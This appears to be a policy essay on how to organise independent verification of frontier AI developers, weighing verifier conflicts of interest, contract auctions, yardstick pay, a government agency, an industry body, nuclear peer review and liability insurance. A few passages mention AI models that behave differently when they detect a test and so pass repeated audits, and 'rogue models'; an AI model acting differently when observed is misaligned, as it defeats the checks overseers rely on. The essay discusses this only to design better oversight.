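A verifier could earn most of its income from deployers and use a separate team to examine frontier developers. To keep each of three developers within the accountants' 15% income limit, it would need $73 million from other customers, or about 2,400 deployers paying $30,000 each. After subtracting the cost of serving them, those deployers would contribute $48 million, which would cover the fixed costs of both parts of the business and let the verifier stay open even if it lost all three developers.

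A rival that served the other two developers would need about 3,100 deployers as clients to meet the same limit. Together, the two firms would serve more than half of the 10,000 deployers, in a market that could otherwise support 100 verifiers. An income limit might therefore make verifiers more independent of developers but reduce competition to serve deployers.

The frontier team might also still depend on its clients even if the firm did not. Losing one developer would reduce the firm's income by only 15%, but the team's by a third. The team's managers might worry about their own jobs, much as partners in a local accounting office might worry about losing its largest client. If the team lost enough clients to become unprofitable, the firm could close it and earn more by serving only deployers. A licence could require the firm to keep the team for several years, but the firm might then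 spend as little on the team as possible.

A developer may also influence the verifier's other clients. Suppose a third of the verifier's 2,400 deployers build their products on one developer's model. If the developer moved to a different verifier and all of those deployers followed its recommendation to do the same, the original verifier would lose about a third of its total income, including the developer's fees. A specialist with three developers would lose as much if one left. Most deployers would probably not switch so readily, but the 15% figure understates the risk. A government could reduce that risk by forbidding developers to recommend verifiers to their customers.

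Serving both developers and deployers creates a further conflict of interest. A verifier that has approved a model may be reluctant to blame it when a deployer's product fails, because doing so would expose the verifier's own mistake in approving it. The government could require a different verifier to investigate serious incidents.

On the other hand, the verifier could learn a lot about a developer's model from the deployers that use it. If 30 unrelated clients reported the same strange behaviour, the verifier's frontier team would know what to look for. Deployers would have to agree to share this information, and the verifier would have to keep their business secrets from the developer. A specialist that served only developers would have much less evidence of how their models behave in ordinary use.

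Only some of the skills needed to audit companies that deploy AI carry over to auditing frontier developers. Both jobs involve checking records, access controls and procedures for handling incidents, and testers use many of the same tricks to manipulate an agent in a shop or in a laboratory. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, so an ordinary certification firm can audit a frontier developer's management. People also move between the two fields. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, was previously METR's chief operating officer.

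But a verifier does not learn from working with hiring tools how to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The verifier would still have to recruit scarce specialists. Income from deployers could help pay them, and the verifier might offer more secure jobs than a specialist firm with two clients.

A large audit firm could instead hire METR or Apollo Research as a subcontractor, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The audit firm would have income from many sources and experience with management and records, while the specialists would test the model for dangerous abilities. The specialists would no longer rely directly on developers' fees, but they might depend on two or three audit firms that had their own reasons to keep the developers happy.

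## Would a single overseer, an industry body or insurers serve a few developers better?

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to lighten a government's work, because officials would supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. With five frontier developers and three private regulators, officials would supervise three organisations instead of five, and their work may not shrink at all. Catastrophes are too rare to show which regulator is lenient, so officials would have to attend assessments or repeat tests, both of which require access to the developers.

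Mark Thomas, a law student at Harvard, makes a similar objection in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He argues that a government that judges verifiers by their results must develop and run its own tests to check those results, so two organisations end up doing the same technical work. Hadfield and Clark see some benefit in the overlap, because several regulators give officials several sources of data and expertise.

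Rival verifiers also cost more than one, since each has its own fixed costs. The table uses the figures from the worked example.

| Verifiers | Total cost of assessing five developers | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55m | $11m |
| 2 | $85m | $17m |
| 3 | $115m | $23m |

On these figures, verification is a natural monopoly.

### Competing for the contract

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that even in a natural monopoly, where a single supplier is cheapest, several companies can compete to become that supplier. He imagined a state that makes car owners buy licence plates, which one factory can produce more cheaply than two. The state invites bids each year and gives the contract to the company that offers the lowest price per plate. If enough qualified companies bid and they don't collude, the winning price will be close to the cost of making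 the plates.

Crocker and Masten's *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (1996) traces the idea further back, to Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 called it "competition for the field" and suggested that companies might bid to supply each house with fresh water for a little over two pence a week.

A government could hold such a contest for the right to verify every frontier developer for five years. In the worked example, bidding could lower the price from $20 million per developer towards $11 million. Developers could not choose their verifier, just as under random assignment.

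Oliver Williamson criticised Demsetz's proposal in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) and returned to it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A licence plate is easy to describe in a contract, but many services are complex and change over time. The lowest price identifies the best bid only if all bidders offer the same thing. If one verifier proposed more biological tests and another proposed more staff inside each developer, a third could underbid them both by planning to do less of everything.

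The winning verifier would have to test models that did not exist when it signed the contract. If the price were fixed, it would lose money whenever the work grew, and would either ask to renegotiate or quietly do less work. If the government agreed to pay whatever the work cost, it would have to audit the verifier's spending. Williamson adds that officials dislike dismissing a contractor they chose, because doing so looks like an admission of error.

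When the contract ended, the existing verifier would have an advantage over its challengers because a government could not transfer what its staff had learned in five years inside the developers. The government could own the tests and computers and lend them to each winner, much as Demsetz thought a new supplier could take over its predecessor's equipment.

Oakland, California, ran into several of these problems after it invited bids for a cable television contract in 1970. The city chose the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service and left the price of extra channels to negotiate later. Disputes followed over price, quality and delays. The 15-year contract allowed for penalties and termination, but the city was unable or unwilling to take over the company's assets and find a new operator.

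Later research on cable television was more favourable. Crocker and Masten describe a study by Robin Prager of 92 Massachusetts communities, most of which had attracted adequate competition and did not suffer unreasonable price rises. Mark Zupan found that only 7 of 3,516 American communities had replaced their cable company at renewal. But a sample of renewed contracts differed significantly from new ones on only two of six terms, so the companies do not seem to have exploited their position much. Zupan attributed this partly to reputation, since a cable company that cheated one town could lose contracts in others. A verifier with a single national contract would have far fewer future customers to lose.

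Crocker and Masten conclude that contracts work least well when a service is unpredictable and the supplier has made investments that are useful to only one customer. They expect continuous regulation to work better in those conditions. In the 19th century, for example, American cities signed contracts for gas, water and trams that typically lasted 20 to 30 years. They tried to fix the resulting problems by adding more detail to the contracts, and eventually left prices and performance to council committees or arbitrators. Frontier verification changes much faster than a water supply, so a government that auctioned the contract for it would probably end up supervising the winner closely too.

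### Comparing one monopoly with another

Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) offers a way to control the costs of monopolies whose customers cannot switch. The regulator pays each monopoly the average cost of comparable monopolies elsewhere instead of its own. A monopoly that saves $1 million keeps the whole amount, because its payment depends only on what the others spend. As they all cut costs, their payments fall.

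The method could work with verifiers that a government assigns to developers. Suppose three verifiers have fixed costs of $25 million, $30 million and $38 million, and each receives the average of the other two's costs. The most expensive would receive $27.5 million and lose $10.5 million. The cheapest would receive $34 million and gain $9 million.

With only two verifiers, each would receive whatever the other spent, so both could profit by agreeing to report inflated costs. Officials could compare a sole national verifier only with foreign bodies such as UK AISI, and a few dissimilar organisations make a poor benchmark. Paying a verifier according to others' costs would also reward it for testing less, so the government would need to compare what verifiers found as well as what they spent.

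### Should the government do the work itself?

A government agency would not depend on developers as clients, and it would not close if one of them disliked its report. It would see all five developers' models, so it could notice a problem the models shared. The law could also give it access to the developers' records and the power to stop a release.

Some members of Congress want the government to do more than rely on private verification. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, has called for compulsory assessments (Miller, 2026). The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act drew opposition from the House Democratic Commission on AI within hours of its release (DLA Piper, 2026). The draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.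 After the attack on Hugging Face, lawmakers also pushed for compulsory testing before deployment. Representative Ted Lieu wanted the federal government to have clear authority to shut down rogue models, according to his office.

Money need not be an obstacle to having a single reviewer. The June draft would have given the responsible agency $100 million a year, partly to oversee the IVOs. In the worked example, a single reviewer needs only $55 million to assess all five developers, although the agency would also have had to set standards. A levy on developers could pay for the reviews without Congress having to approve the money each year.

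The agency would find it harder to recruit unless the law exempted it from government pay scales. Hadfield and Clark doubt that even the best engineers, if the agency could hire them, would have enough incentive to invent new methods.

With so few developers, almost every decision would affect a particular company that ministers knew well. An official who relaxes a rule for 1,000 companies has to justify it to many people, but it's easier to make a quiet exception for one. The agency might also be too harsh on a developer that had annoyed the president. The White House had restricted advanced models from both OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, citing possible security risks. Outsiders would find it hard to judge such decisions if the only technical assessment came from the government that made them.

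Officials would still need political courage to license private verifiers and act on their reports. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model cannot make an unwilling government regulate. But a private report at least gives Congress and the courts something to compare with the government's decision.

### An industry body under public supervision

Thomas prefers an industry body modelled on FINRA, the single private regulator of American securities dealers. FINRA gets its $1.3 billion budget from the industry and can fine its members or ban them from trading. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and currently requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry.

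The AI version would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that in April 2026 included every major frontier developer except xAI. Congress would make membership compulsory and create an agency to supervise it. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and could lend safety researchers to the committees that wrote the rules. Small changes, such as updating a test, could take effect immediately, but the agency could reverse them. The body could suspend a model that a developer released without completing the required tests.

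This arrangement would make good use of the developers' knowledge. It would also let them agree on safety rules without breaking competition law, and no developer would lose business by being the only one to follow them. However, any compulsory rule can prevent that loss of business, and a market of private verifiers would too if they were all equally strict.

The main difficulty is that an AI body would have few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with great political influence. If only the five likely top-tier developers joined and each had a board seat, an independent majority would require at least six other directors. With six, the developers could win a vote by voting together and persuading one independent director. They often disagree, but they share an interest in shorter tests and earlier releases.

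Expelling a member would also be far more serious than it is at FINRA, which can ban one of 3,000 brokers and leave customers with plenty of others. A ban on one frontier developer could cut off a service that millions of people use. Thomas recommends strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also sees an advantage in having few members, because the public and the agency could watch each one closely, whereas Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, was one of thousands of brokers.

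### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies created a more collegial body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies. It grades the plants and tells chief executives how theirs compare, but does not publish the reports. The companies' mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Thomas notes that the industry turned to self-regulation after government regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident.

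The nuclear companies had good reason to be strict with one another, because a second serious accident might have closed all their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Frontier developers may be in a similar position, since a catastrophe caused by one could lead governments to restrict them all. They could also learn from one another's accidents and near misses, as nuclear operators do.

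But in INPO's early years, most nuclear companies had local monopolies, so they could show their methods to visitors from another company without losing business. An AI developer that did the same would be admitting people from the companies most eager to copy its models and recruit its staff.

Peer reviewers may also be lenient with a company that will soon review them. If five developers chose lead reviewers by lot each year, a company would have a 25% chance of leading the review of its own reviewer the following year. With 50 companies, the chance would be about 2%. Permanent staff could lead the inspections instead, but the industry body would need the same scarce specialists as any other verifier.

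INPO also had a government regulator behind it, and peer pressure works better when ignoring it might lead to a closure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

### Would insurers be stricter?

Unlike a verifier, an insurer must pay for the damage if it misjudges its client, which gives it a reason to be strict. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for this reason. Developers could still look for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that offered low premiums to a careless developer would risk its own money.

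LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a related argument by someone who works for an AI insurance start-up. Making a house more fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner does not benefit from their safety and may spend too little on it. A company that insures the whole street saves money on every house the work protects. Similarly, an insurer that covered all five developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. But it would have a monopoly, or close to it, so gaining this benefit would mean giving up much of the competition between insurers.

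Ordinary insurance relies on large numbers of customers. If 100,000 homeowners each have an independent 1% chance of a fire in a year, an insurer can expect about 1,000 claims, and the total will usually be within a few percent of that. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage in a year, the expected loss is $2.5 billion a year, so the insurer must charge each developer at least $500 million. In about 95% of years it pays nothing. But when a claim comes, it needs at least $50 billion, which is 20 years of premiums, and the claim could come in the first year.

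Correlated risks make this worse. Developers use similar methods and sometimes the same contractors, so one flaw could affect several of them. If a shared flaw had a 1% annual chance of causing all five losses at once, the expected loss would still be $2.5 billion a year. But the insurer would need $250 billion to pay the claims, so five such developers don't form an insurable pool by themselves.

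An insurer can combine a few unusual risks with many unrelated ones, such as storms and factory fires, and pass some of the loss to other insurers. That helps only if insurers can absorb the loss and roughly estimate how likely it is. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private insurers covers a nuclear plant for only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft is covered for $750 million to $2 billion.

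Insurers already hesitate to cover much smaller AI losses. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards they describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law makes clear who is liable.

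A low limit on the insurance would also give the insurer less reason to be strict. For example, a $10 million review might reduce a developer's yearly chance of causing $50 billion of damage from 1% to 0.8%. This would prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year, so the review would be worth buying. But an insurer whose policy paid at most $500 million would save an average of only $1 million a year, so it would not pay for the review.

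The developers could insure one another instead. If a nuclear accident causes more than $500 million of damage, American law requires the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. Five developers could match that by promising $3 billion each, which is less than three weeks of Anthropic's reported revenue. Each would then have a financial interest in the others' safety. But a catastrophe might also drive away their customers and investors, leaving the developers unable to pay.

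Investors could provide the money in advance through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests. They would place it in a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. The bonds could spread the risk among many people, but $50 billion of cover would need $50 billion in the fund. Investors would also want someone to assess each developer's risk. If the developer chose and paid the assessor, the assessor would have the same conflict of interest that distorted credit ratings.

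A government can absorb larger losses than any insurer. CSIS proposes public support for catastrophic losses, like that for nuclear accidents, and also favours licensed IVOs to give insurers better information. Trout (2024) would have the government run a compulsory disaster insurance programme, with independent experts helping to estimate the risks. Developers above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, so a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large runs unless someone assessed their safeguards and adjusted the fee.

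No insurance payment can reverse a catastrophe that kills many people. Compulsory insurance would still encourage developers to prevent smaller accidents, but its effect on the worst ones depends on inspections beforehand. Insurers or the government would have to find competent inspectors.

### What would a single overseer lose?

Supporters of regulatory markets object that a sole overseer might settle on one way of testing and stop looking for better ones. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Fathom's Andrew Freedman called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom (2026) praised the bill for licensing competing organisations that could improve their methods, instead of writing a single testing method into law. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the Act would turn verification into a field of its own that would attract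 engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

Relying on one organisation's methods is dangerous, even if that organisation is honest and well funded, because repeating a test does not correct its flaws. If an overseer's six-monthly tests cannot identify a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being observed, the model will pass every time. A rival verifier that examined the model's internal workings might catch it on the first attempt.

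Fathom has been less certain that competition suits the largest developers. In its June essay, it listed whether to have one IVO or several as an open question. It wanted mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for other harms, and wrote that "a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one".

A single overseer could still get second opinions by hiring outside teams to test the same models in different ways. In the worked example, the $30 million a year it saves by replacing two verifiers would pay for several such teams. They would not need to win developers as clients, and a specialist could contribute one good method even if it couldn't run a whole assessment. But the overseer might be reluctant to rehire a team that kept finding problems its own staff had missed.
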